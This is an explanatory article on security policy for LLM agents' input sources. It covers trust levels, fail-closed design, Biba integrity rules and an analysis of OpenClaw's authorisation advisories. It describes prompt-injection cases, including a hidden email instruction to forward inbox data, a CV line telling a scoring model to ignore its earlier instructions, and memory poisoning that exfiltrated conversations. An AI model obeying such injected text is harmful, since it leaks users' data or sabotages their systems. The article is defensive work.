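# Security policy for the input sources of LLM agents: trust levels and failure behaviour

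## What an agent reads, and what it means to trust it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in a passage of text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM agent is a larger program built around such a model, in which the model's output can set off actions such as running a search, editing a file or sending a message. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. An agent reads instructions from its operator (whoever sets it up and runs it), requests from its user, web pages, files, notes from earlier sessions and sometimes messages from other agents. A security policy for input sources sets in advance how far to trust each of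 these, what text from each may influence, and what the program does when a check on that text fails.

Such a policy mainly guards against prompt injection, in which someone places text in an input so that the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the operator or user. Prompt injection is older than agents, but as the Frontier Model Forum argues, agents make it more dangerous because a successful attack can now change a system or cause an action in the world. The Forum gives the hypothetical example of an email from an unknown sender whose hidden instructions lead the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Every step (reading, searching, forwarding) is an ordinary function of an email assistant, so the attack doesn't require any software to break.

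### The agent loop

A concrete account of how an agent runs comes from Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Codex CLI is OpenAI's agent for writing software, and it works on the user's own machine. Stripped down, the loop goes like this:

1. The program assembles a prompt from several sources. Developers often call this text the context, or the context window, after the limit on its length.
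2. The program sends the prompt to the model, which receives it as tokens (whole numbers that stand for pieces of text) and produces new tokens in reply.
3. The reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".
4. If it is a tool call, the program carries it out. The model only proposes.
5. The program appends the result to the prompt and returns to step 2, until the model produces a message with no tool call.

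An agent can go through this loop hundreds of times for one user request, and each pass includes the content of earlier passes. The model therefore still sees a sentence from a file the agent opened at the start when it proposes a command much later. If the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, so the sentence may survive in condensed form.

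The first prompt already contains text from several authors. Codex includes instructions written for the particular model, definitions of the tools, a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which shell commands run), optional settings from the user's configuration, "user instructions" gathered from several places, a note on the current folder, and finally the user's typed request. Some tool definitions can come from outside servers, which may change their list of tools during a conversation. Each item has a role, and the roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. A role does not identify who wrote an item, since the gathered instructions, the note on the current folder (which the program writes) and the typed request all have the role "user".

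### One stream of text

Roles and separators give the prompt a visible structure, but the model processes all of it as one sequence. Ordinary programs have separate interfaces for different kinds of input. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM agents as holding everything in a single context memory, where untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

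People usually compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs have no such separation because they only predict the next token. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview. The model may do so, because it receives both the recruiter's instructions and the CV as text to continue. Security people call this indirect prompt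 injection because the attacker never uses the system himself.

Developers can make the attack harder by training models to give precedence to higher-priority instructions, marking off outside text, and running detectors over it. David C thinks these measures reduce the risk but doubts that anything will remove it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences built into the model. The conjecture is extrapolated from a long run of broken defences, and a better model could yet prove it wrong. But a developer who ships an agent today has to plan for some injected text succeeding. David C therefore treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with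 lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. If the confusion can't be prevented, the remaining option is to use ordinary code outside the model to limit what the model can do.

Much useful work depends on an agent acting on outside text. For example, an agent may need to follow a configuration file or learn from a web page how a service works. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress such text, which the tasks in those benchmarks rarely need. The same defences did poorly on tasks that do need it. A policy therefore has to distinguish between sources rather than block them all.

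### An example agent

In an invented example, a public software project collects bug reports, known as issues, on a website where anyone with an account can file one. The project's maintainers run an agent that sorts new issues. The agent reads the maintainers' instructions and chat messages, descriptions of its tools, the issues (including their titles and author names), and files from the project's folder. It also has a memory. At the end of each run, the program saves a few notes that the model has written, and it loads them at the start of the next run.

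The agent has four tools. It can read an issue, read a file, post a comment and write a file.

An attacker needs only an account and one issue. If the text of that issue steers the model, the attacker gains roughly what the tools allow. If the folder holds private reports of unfixed security holes, the agent could post one as a public comment. It could alter the script that builds the software, which would affect everyone who installs the next version. Or it could save a false note that a certain account belongs to a maintainer, which would mislead it in every later run. Something similar to this last attack has happened. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an untrusted document or website could plant instructions in the memory feature of ChatGPT's macOS app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading invisible images whose web addresses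 contained the text.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that practitioners check agents for the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The issue-sorting agent has all three. Moving the private reports to another machine would remove the first and stop that leak, but it would not protect the build script. The trifecta tests for data theft, and an agent that can write files also needs protection against sabotage.

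### Four questions inside the word "trusted"

When developers call a source trusted, they may mean that the sender is who they claim to be, that the content is true, that the agent may follow instructions in it, or that it may be shown to anyone. An email can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose the maintainers of a software project connect a mailbox to their agent, and a message with a valid digital signature arrives from Dana, an engineer at a company that uses the software. Dana writes that the latest version fixed a crash, asks the agent to delete the old workaround from the code, and mentions a product that her company has not announced.

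| Question | Answer for Dana's email | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sender who she claims to be? | Yes | The signature matches the key on record for Dana |
| Is the content true? | No | She tested one machine, and the crash persists on others |
| May the content give instructions? | No | Only maintainers decide what goes into the code |
| Who may see it? | Dana and the maintainers | It mentions an unannounced product |

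The signature is evidence only of identity, and even then it proves only that somebody used Dana's key. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, separates two of these questions by distinguishing authentication, which verifies who is making a request, from authorisation, which grants access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this distinction to agents. Authentication establishes an input's origin, not its safety or correctness, so it must not confer trust automatically.

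The answers differ for other senders. A maintainer who is allowed to give instructions can still be mistaken about the crash, and an anonymous stranger with no authority may publicly file an accurate report.

Truth is harder to handle, because no check on the sender can establish it. False content can also do harm even when the model obeys no instruction in it. If an issue names the wrong file as the cause of a bug, and a maintainer has told the agent to fix the bug, the agent may overwrite a working file while following a legitimate instruction. A policy can still limit how much damage a false statement can cause.

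Sorting inputs by channel is therefore not enough. In their survey, Wang and colleagues treat the operator's and user's prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as partly trusted. That is reasonable for comparing attacks across dozens of papers. But in the example agent, a stranger's issue and a maintainer's comment under it both arrive as tool results, and a maintainer can paste a stranger's text into the chat.

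### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | In the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input source | Any channel through which text or data reaches the agent | The title of an issue |
| Sink | An operation with an effect that an attacker might want | Writing a file |
| Trust boundary | A point where data from a less trusted source reaches a component with more authority | A stranger's issue enters the prompt of a model that can propose file changes |
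| Integrity label | A mark on a piece of data for how far the operator trusts its origin | "From a stranger" on the text of an issue |
| Confidentiality label | A mark on a piece of data for who may receive it | "Maintainers only" on a report of an unfixed security hole |
| Fail closed | To refuse the action when a check gives no valid answer | The lookup of who asked for a change times out, and the program leaves the file alone |
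| Fail open | To let the action proceed when a check gives no valid answer | The same lookup times out, and the program writes the file |

An operator also gives each source a trust level, its place on a scale that governs what its content may influence. The scale may have two or more steps, and some schemes use sets of names instead. Integrity and confidentiality have separate labels because a single "trusted" or "untrusted" label would get one of them wrong for a source like Dana's email. That email is low in integrity, since it may not direct changes to the code, and it is also restricted in confidentiality.

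Most research on attacks focuses on integrity. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 describe attempts to compromise it, mostly by hijacking the agent's actions or goal, and four describe attempts to obtain confidential data. The proportions may be quite different among real attackers.

### Denial by default, and levels of integrity

Failing closed comes from work on time-shared computers, where many people used one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder list "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles and credit it to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system gives access only to those with explicit permission, rather than to everyone it doesn't exclude. They argue that the designers of a large system will overlook something. If the designers forget to permit a legitimate user, she complains and they find the error quickly, whereas an intruder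 they forget to exclude gets access, and nobody notices in normal use.

Strictly, this rule covers only the case where no permission exists. Failing closed extends it to the case where the program can't find out whether one exists. The same argument applies, because a wrongly refused comment draws a complaint, while a wrongly permitted one looks like any other comment. Massacci, a computer scientist at the University of Trento, points out that the principle assumes denied access is a safe state, which is not true everywhere.

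Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder note that this calls for a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Agents have trouble meeting this requirement because the program can trace a proposed tool call to the model, but not to the particular text in the prompt that led to it.

Integrity levels offer a way to work without that knowledge. They come from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report that K. J. Biba wrote for the US Air Force. Military systems at the time ranked information by the harm that disclosure would do. Biba's counterexample was a database of interstate transport routes. Anyone may read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, since logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency. No single security level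 expresses both requirements. He therefore gave programs and data a separate integrity level: programs according to the trustworthiness of their users, and data according to the damage that sabotage could do. (An integrity label in an agent ranks data by origin instead, but Biba's rules still apply.)

Each program p has a level i(p), and each piece of data d has a level i(d). Under Biba's strict policy, a program may read data only if i(p) ≤ i(d) and may modify data only if i(d) ≤ i(p), so it can't read anything less trustworthy than itself or modify anything more trustworthy. If a program reads d₁ and then writes d₂, the two rules give i(d₂) ≤ i(p) ≤ i(d₁). The same holds along a chain of any length, so information never moves to a higher level than the one it started at.

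Under these rules an agent at the maintainers' level could never open a stranger's issue. Biba's more lenient "low-water mark" policy lets the program read anything, but after each reading the program's level falls to min(i(p), i(d)), the lower of its own level and that of what it read. David C recommends nearly the same rule for LLMs: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. He takes the rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

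MITRE's report describes the low-water mark as having "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program can lock itself out of its own work by reading untrusted input, and the only way to recover is to restart it. The issue-sorting agent would lose write access to the project's files as soon as it read a stranger's report. It could presumably still post comments, as any stranger can, and if it had read the private security reports, it could leak them in a comment. To prevent that, the agent needs the confidentiality label as well.

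## What goes wrong when each developer decides alone

Suppose two maintainers of the example project share the work on the issue-sorting agent. One writes the code that receives chat messages, which identifies maintainers by their account numbers. The other writes the code that reads issues, which identifies them by their login names, even though the issue website lets people change those names. Both parts work when the developers try them. But if a maintainer gives up her login name and a stranger takes it, the issue-reading code gives the stranger a maintainer's authority, while the chat code does not. Biba's integrity rules can't prevent this, because the program assigns the stranger's text the wrong trust level before any rule applies.

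Something close to this happened many times in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It can execute commands, edit files and operate a browser, and users instruct it through messaging services such as Telegram, Slack and Discord. Anyone whose messages pass the sender check can therefore direct those tools. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A security advisory is a public notice of a flaw, usually with the affected versions and the fix.

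### Where the advisories fell

The three researchers, all at Texas A&M University, sorted the advisories by the part of the system an attacker would deal with, and mapped each part to the stages of an attack at which it matters. For selected flaws, they compared the code before and after the repair. They don't explain in the paper how they placed an advisory that involved two parts, or whether a second person checked the sorting, so small differences between the counts mean little.

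| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories in the February snapshot | Advisories by 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages between the other parts | 40 | 121 |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages from 15 platforms and check who sent them | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 40 | 69 |
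| Container | Confines tools to a restricted environment | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | Load add-ons written by other people | 7 | 28 |
| Context window | Holds everything the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Three smaller parts | Host system, model provider's interface, messages between agents | 0 | 6 |

Most of these are flaws in ordinary code rather than in the model. The command policy, for example, checked a command by its text. It banned one option of the `sort` program by its full name, but `sort` also accepts shortened option names. The fix expands shortened names before looking them up and refuses any it can't identify. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), a later study of the same project, used a standard catalogue of software weaknesses instead of a map of the system. Of the 521 weaknesses it classified, 184 (35%) fell under access control, the kind of failure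 that matters most to a policy on input sources.

### A name as the key to an allowlist

OpenClaw connects to each messaging platform through an adapter, a piece of code that translates between the two. It had fifteen adapters, each with its own sender check. The operator lists the people who may use the agent in a setting called `allowFrom`, and the adapter checks each incoming message's sender against this allowlist.

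A message usually carries at least two fields that could identify its sender. One is a permanent ID that the platform assigns, often a long number. Another is a name that the user picks and may change. Thirteen of the advisories describe adapters that accepted the name as identification.

Two of them concern Telegram and Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can host themselves:

| | Nextcloud Talk | Telegram |
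|---|---|---|
| Permanent field | Account ID | Numeric user ID |
| Changeable field | Display name | `@username` |
| Check before the repair | Either field may match the list | Either field may match the list |
| Check after the repair | Only the account ID may match | Only the numeric ID may match |
| How the wrong person could match | A user changes her display name to a listed ID | A listed user gives up a username and someone else claims it |

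In OpenClaw's Nextcloud Talk plugin, the function that compared senders could report a match by wildcard, ID or name, so its developers had accepted names knowingly. The fix removed the display name from the function's inputs and "name" from its possible results. OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, whose compiler checks such declarations, so any code that still relied on a name match would now produce an error before the program ran. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026), the flaw affected only people who had installed the plugin separately.

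An automated test for the Telegram adapter checked that it allowed group messages from senders listed by username, and the test passed. The repair changed the expected number of processed messages from one to zero, so the same test now checks that the adapter blocks such messages. Before that, anyone who removed the flaw would have seen the test fail and might have concluded that they had broken something. Nextcloud Talk's tests had confirmed name matching in the same way. Tests like these show that the code does what its author intended, but someone still has to consider what happens when the sender is dishonest.

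Suwansathit and colleagues emphasise that these repairs mostly delete code, which means the developers could have written the safe version from the start. That is true of the comparison itself, but the Telegram repair also had to deal with lists that operators had already filled with usernames. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026), the new version rejects those entries, warns about them in a security audit, and offers a tool that tries to replace each username with a number. The tool has to look up the username's current holder on Telegram. If the name changed hands before the operator ran the tool, the new holder's number presumably goes on the list permanently, so the operator needs to check the result.

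The details of the thirteen cases differ. OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, so two different names could end up the same, according to the GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass* (2026). On Matrix, a network of independent chat servers, an address consists of a local name and a server. The Matrix adapter accepted the display name. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026), it also accepted the local name without checking the server, so `alice` on one server could pass for `alice` on another.

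### The same decision, made several times

Developers chose names partly for usability, not only through oversight. Names are easier to type and to recognise in a list than eighteen-digit numbers. According to a comment in the Google Chat adapter, email addresses, which can also change, "remain supported for usability". OpenClaw's documentation showed Discord allowlists containing names such as "alice" and "bob".

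After the reports arrived, developers repaired the adapters in different ways. The Telegram adapter rejected usernames. The release notes in OpenClaw's *fix(security): fail closed parsed chat allowlist* show that the Discord adapter at first kept matching by name and only warned the operator. The same change also repaired a sender check in the adapter for BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. That adapter had processed messages from unauthorised senders when the allowlist was empty. An operator with three channels could face three different rules for deciding who was on a list.

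On 24 February, OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* made permanent identifiers the default in six channels: Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams, Mattermost and IRC. Operators who still want names have to turn on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. The change also replaced the names in the documentation with numbers and reversed the Google Chat test, which had expected an email address to match. The six channels now shared a rule, but the Google Chat and IRC adapters each kept their own matching code, and the developers added the new option to each separately.

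The rule also covered only some of the lists. A later change, OpenClaw's *fix(routing): require ids for slack and msteams allowlists*, extended it to the names of channels and teams on Slack and Microsoft Teams. A separate fix, listed in the release notes, did the same for groups on the messaging service Zalo.

The error came back. *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that Discord lists could match changeable display names in versions before 2026.5.7, which came more than two months after the February change. The GitLab Advisory Database's *Matrix allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026) reports the same error for Matrix, although version 2026.2.2 had already included a repair for it in the Matrix adapter.

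VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, a news report on another analyst's findings, attributes the problem to how the adapters prepared the operator's list at startup. They looked up any names on it and stored the IDs they found. If somebody else had taken a listed name by then, the adapter stored that person's ID. Each adapter prepared its list separately, and the analyst found the problem in five of them. The report is second-hand, though it fits the official notices. The adapters followed the February rule on what to compare with an incoming sender, since they compared permanent IDs when a message arrived, but they had filled the list from names.

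### Webhooks that accepted unsigned notices

Another ten of the channel advisories concern webhooks. A webhook is a web address where a program receives notices from another service, for instance that a message or phone call has come in. Anyone who learns the address can send data to it, so the service attaches proof of origin, which the program has to verify. If the program skips that step, even a perfect allowlist won't stop forged notices, because an attacker can name any sender and include the correct permanent ID.

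Telnyx is a telephone service that signs its notices with a private key. The receiver verifies them with the matching public key, which the operator has to enter in the settings. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw is Missing Webhook Authentication in Telnyx Provider Allows Unauthenticated Requests* (2026) explains that the flawed version of OpenClaw could accept unsigned notices if the operator had not entered a key. The code in OpenClaw's *fix(voice-call): fail closed when Telnyx webhook public key missing* shows that the program allowed this when the operator's policy for incoming calls was "open" or "disabled", and required a key only if the policy restricted callers. An operator who accepts calls from anyone has not agreed to let anyone impersonate the telephone company, but the developers had probably reasoned that such an operator didn't need to verify anything. In Saltzer and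 Schroeder's terms, the code skipped authentication because the authorisation policy was lenient.

The repaired version refuses notices when it has no key, whatever the policy on callers. Developers can still turn off verification while testing on their own machines, but they must do so with an explicit setting, and the program prints a warning.

Telegram's webhooks use a shared secret instead of a signature. The GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has a Telegram webhook request forgery* (2026) reports that OpenClaw could accept webhook requests without checking for the secret if the operator had not set one. Webhook mode was off by default, which limited the number of people affected.

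The flaw in the code for Twilio, another telephone service, had a different origin. Some developers test on their own machines through ngrok, a service that gives a local program a temporary public address. OpenClaw had an option for users of ngrok's free version that accepted Twilio's notices even if their signatures were invalid. The documentation described this one line below a statement that "signature verification is always enforced". According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Twilio voice-call webhook auth bypass when ngrok loopback compatibility is enabled* (2026), the option still exists but no longer skips the check. It now lets OpenClaw reconstruct the public address, which OpenClaw needs to verify the signature. The exception had apparently been a workaround for this address problem, and it stayed in the product as a documented feature.

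Suwansathit and colleagues write that such exceptions effectively disabled the checks in production. The advisory doesn't support that claim for Twilio, where the option was off by default and the risk arose mostly when a developer exposed a test machine. A documented exception creates risk more gradually. Once the manual lists it as an option with a drawback, a reviewer has no reason to report it as a mistake, and users may turn it on when they struggle to get webhooks working.

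The other twelve of the 35 advisories concern adapters that leaked credentials, for example by writing them to logs, or that passed outside text to the model.

### Why the researchers call the cause architectural

Suwansathit and colleagues use "architectural" to mean that the cause lies in how the project divided decisions among its components. They argue that every platform concerned documents which of its fields is permanent, yet developers working on different adapters repeatedly chose the changeable one. They conclude that when a dozen people make the same mistake, better instructions to each of them are unlikely to prevent the next one, so the project should make the choice for them.

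The pattern also appears outside messaging. OpenClaw has separate write and admin permissions for operators, but according to an entry in the GitLab Advisory Database, the command for editing allowlists did not enforce the separation. The report's reviewers noted that an earlier advisory described the same kind of error in another command.

The researchers propose a shared function, `resolveAllowlistIdentity`, to which each platform's adapter would pass the whole message. The function would return only the permanent ID to compare with the list, so later code could not match the display name by mistake. They say this function, "implemented once and audited once", would have prevented all thirteen advisories.

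This is plausible for Nextcloud Talk and Telegram, but somebody would still have to specify for the function which field is permanent on each of fifteen platforms, and could get one wrong. The fifteen answers would, however, be together in one file, under a heading for the permanent field. An entry that read "display name" would look odd there, whereas it had looked like a convenience in a separate adapter, among hundreds of lines about message formats.

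The proposed function would also have missed the later flaws, because it works on incoming messages and those adapters went wrong earlier, when they turned the names on the operator's list into IDs. To catch them, shared code would also have to read the list and reject or query any entry that isn't a permanent ID.

The adapters may also be less independent than claimed. The researchers describe the Nextcloud Talk and Telegram code as independent codebases, but both belong to one project and return their results in the same form, and the paper mentions a file of shared allowlist code. The documentation also recommends names, so some of these developers may have copied the mistake from another adapter. In that case, OpenClaw's problem would be as much a bad convention that nobody was responsible for as developers deciding alone. Shared code would help either way, but thirteen copied errors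 are weaker evidence of what the next developer will do than thirteen independent ones.

### One project under heavy scrutiny

OpenClaw gathered more than 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026, and security researchers began examining it at the same time. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 followed in the second half of February, and 247 after that. Advisory counts reflect how much attention a project gets as well as its quality. Advisories for the channels rose from 35 to 119 in about two months, a larger increase than in any other part. One reason may be that once a flaw in one adapter is published, everybody knows where to look in the other fourteen.

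The project's reporting rules also affect the counts. OpenClaw doesn't accept reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary, so the context window's total of only 11 advisories is weak evidence of how often injected text succeeds. Two advisories can also describe the same flaw. The text of the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has a potential access-group authorization bypass if channel type lookup fails* (2026) describes the missing Telegram webhook secret again, although its title is about a different problem. Other counts differ widely. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites public trackers with just over 100 advisories in the first five months after the project became well known.

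The researchers also generalise further than their close reading allows. They attribute the volume of channel advisories partly to changeable sender names, which they call "a single recurring root cause". Their close reading covers the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot, and only 13 of those have that cause. They don't break down the 84 later advisories by cause.

Attention can't explain the repetition, however. It affects how many flaws people find, and it doesn't put the same flaw into a dozen adapters.

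Haste is a better rival explanation. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes OpenClaw's design as favouring rapid deployment over strict isolation. A rushed team makes mistakes however it divides the work, and a rushed shared function might have used display names for all fifteen platforms. Haste would also explain why nobody built a shared function. It explains less well what happened after February, when the project had a written rule against the error but still shipped it in several adapters. That looks more like the result of enforcing one rule in many places.

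Suwansathit and colleagues present OpenClaw as representative of agent frameworks but examine no other, and *ASTELD* calls its security history unlike that of any earlier open-source project. A better test would compare OpenClaw with an agent that has as many messaging platforms and is under similar scrutiny, but whose developers handled sender identity in shared code from the beginning. The study is good evidence that when checks are separate, an error can be fixed in one and remain in others, but it doesn't show how common this is in other projects.

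### The case for deciding locally

An adapter's developers know their platform better than anyone else on the project, and several of these flaws show how much that knowledge matters. Someone who had only worked with Telegram could easily drop the server from a Matrix address. IRC has no permanent user number, so OpenClaw uses a combination of nickname, username and host as the most stable identity available. Webhook authentication also varies by platform. Suwansathit and colleagues write as if the repairs applied HMAC-SHA256 signatures everywhere, but Telnyx uses Ed25519 signatures and Telegram sends a secret token. A central developer who took their description literally would break both webhooks.

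A mistake in shared code also affects every channel at once, and OpenClaw has had such mistakes too. One allowlist controls who, on any channel, may have the agent run commands directly on the host computer. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-f6h3-846h-2r8w*, this shared check had the same error that sharing was supposed to prevent, since it accepted changeable names and even considered fields that identify a message's recipient. Another shared list, for commands, could mistake a conversation's identifier for a sender's, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (2026). The two largest counts outside the messaging channels belong to the gateway and the command policy, both central components.

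A centralised check can still be wrong, but it is easier to repair. Version 2026.2.22 fixed the list for host commands in every channel, whereas the adapters were still receiving fixes for changeable names in May.

The spread of a central mistake to every channel also matters less in an agent than in a set of unrelated websites, because all the channels lead to the same tools and an attacker needs only the weakest one. Suppose, for illustration, that any sender check has a one in ten chance of being wrong and that an operator uses three channels. With three independent checks, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With one shared check, it is 10%. If developers copy each other's mistakes, as they may have done in OpenClaw, the first figure falls towards the second. The shared check does have to be at least roughly as good as the separate ones. With a 30% chance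 of error, it would be worse than all three together, which is a reason to review it more carefully.

The argument about platform knowledge is harder to answer, and the best reply is to divide the decision. Only someone who knows Matrix can say that an address is incomplete without its server, but anyone can decide that display names don't count or that a missing key means refusal. Suwansathit and colleagues propose this division for webhooks, in which each platform keeps its own verification code behind a common interface and all of it must pass the same tests. One test would send a notice with no key configured and check that it is refused, which would have caught the Telnyx and Telegram flaws before release. The project has moved some way in this direction, since its Telnyx repair included a centralised helper for verification.

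Shared code needs safe defaults. OpenClaw had a central guard against configuration changes by the model, which relied on a manually maintained list of protected settings. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* reports that the list didn't keep up with the configuration, which left new sensitive settings unprotected. The fix replaced it with a list of the only settings the model may change, so forgetting to add a setting now leads to a complaint rather than a vulnerability.

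The two maintainers of the issue-sorting agent could split their work the same way. The one who knows the chat service would record which of its fields holds the account number, and the other would do the same for the issue website. Neither would write the check that compares the account number with the list of maintainers. Both services would share one check, which would accept only account numbers and refuse any sender without one.

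## Listing every input source

A shared sender check protects only the text that passes through it. OpenClaw's Slack adapter checked who had sent each message, but the program could also copy the Slack channel's topic and description into the system prompt. Someone who could edit the topic could therefore get text into the prompt without sending the agent a message. NVD's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records the flaw in versions up to 2026.2.2. To catch such flaws, a developer needs a list of everything that reaches the model and everyone who can write each item.

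### Starting from the code that builds the prompt

The code that assembles the prompt is a better place to start listing inputs than documentation or diagrams, which show the inputs that developers planned for and can miss others. All text must pass through this code to reach the model.

1. Find every call site, meaning every place in the program that sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. There may be several, such as a separate request that shortens a long conversation.
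2. For each call site, write down every piece of text in the request, including the names, dates and tool definitions that the program adds itself.
3. Trace each piece back through variables, files and databases to the place where it entered the program.
4. Write down everyone who can change the text at that place, whether or not they normally do.
5. If different people can write to different parts of a piece, give each part its own row.
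6. Save a few complete prompts from real runs and match every line to a row. A line without a row means that something is missing from the list.

The fourth step usually takes the longest, because one person's text can reach the prompt through several intermediate steps. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) draws permissions as a graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A may access or influence B. A reviewer can follow the arrows backwards from the prompt. In the issue-sorting agent, they lead from the memory file to the model that wrote it, then to an issue the model read, and then to the stranger who wrote the issue. The stranger therefore counts as one of the memory file's writers.

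### Three questions at each boundary

Finding where input text could do harm takes more than a list of who can write it. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, an audit from the University at Buffalo, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) mapped how data moves through OpenClaw and found three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools and skills, and where it contacts outside services. For each, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two.

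Here are the answers for the issue-sorting agent. Saving a note has its own row because the Buffalo researchers list the code that writes memory among the components that must guard against outside text.

| Boundary | Attacker-controlled data | Privileged operation | Component between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text enters the agent | Title and body of an issue | The model proposes tool calls with this text in its prompt | Prompt builder |
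| The agent saves a note | A false statement from an issue | The program loads the note in later runs | Memory writer |
| The agent hands work to a tool | A file path and new content, proposed by a model that has read the issue | The program overwrites the file | Tool dispatcher |
| The agent contacts an outside service | The text of a comment | The website publishes it | The code that connects to the website |

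In the third row, the attacker's data arrives as the model's own output. In its security guidance for Agent Framework, Microsoft tells developers to treat any tool argument the model generates as untrusted, as they would input to a web service.

If nobody can name a component for the last column, the reviewer has found a gap. If somebody can, someone still has to read that component's code. Zhang and colleagues point out that every component of an agent like OpenClaw runs with the agent's full privileges, so nothing inside the program limits the damage from a fault in one of them.

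Software can do part of the searching. The Buffalo team wrote rules for two programs that scan source code for risky patterns, then tested the rules on 217 OpenClaw advisories it had not used to write them. One scanner, CodeQL, detected 75.1% of these flaws with the new rules and 13.8% with its standard security rules. On current code, however, the new rules raised so many false alarms that the results needed substantial manual sorting. The rules may also do worse on other agents, because they were written and tested on advisories from the same project.

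### The kinds of source

Most agents have only some of the sources below, but a reviewer should check for all of them.

| Kind of source | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Operator instructions | The operator, and anyone with write access to the place that holds them |
| User messages | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes or forwards |
| Chat history | Everyone in the conversation, the model, and anyone who can alter the stored copy |
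| Retrieved documents | The authors and editors of the collection, which on the open web means anyone |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote the data that the tool fetched, and whoever runs the tool |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer or publisher |
| Skills and repository instruction files | The skill's publisher, or anyone whose changes the repository's owners accept |
| Memory | The model, under the influence of anything it has read |
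| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and everyone who can write to that agent's inputs |
| Configuration | The operator, add-ons, and the agent itself if it can change its settings |
| Error text | The developers of the failing program, and the author of any value that the error repeats |

Chat history can be unsafe even when the program itself saved it. Microsoft warns that someone who breaks into the storage could change the roles of saved messages so that the agent trusts them more. It advises developers to treat a session restored from an untrusted place as untrusted input.

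A message's role can also hide its author even when nobody has broken in. OpenClaw lets one agent send a prompt to another, and it stored these prompts with the role "user" because model providers' interfaces expect user and assistant turns to alternate. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that neither the receiving model nor the code that built its memory could distinguish such a prompt from something a person had typed. An attacker who influenced one agent could therefore give instructions to any other agent it could contact. The fix kept the role but added a separate field for the message's origin.

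Tool descriptions often come from strangers. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which each server describes the tools it offers. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) counts thousands of servers contributed by the community. These descriptions can affect security even if the model ignores them. According to GitLab's *GHSA-7jx5-9fjg-hp4m* (2026), one part of OpenClaw could approve tool calls automatically based on untrusted tool metadata and loose rules about names, so a malicious tool could avoid the prompt asking the user for approval.

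A publisher can also change a tool after the operator has reviewed it. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026), which summarises a white paper by the vendor Noma Security, notes that an agent set to use the latest version of a server fetches new code each time it loads. Skills, by contrast, are usually static files that someone has to update by hand. The inventory should therefore record the version as well as the publisher.

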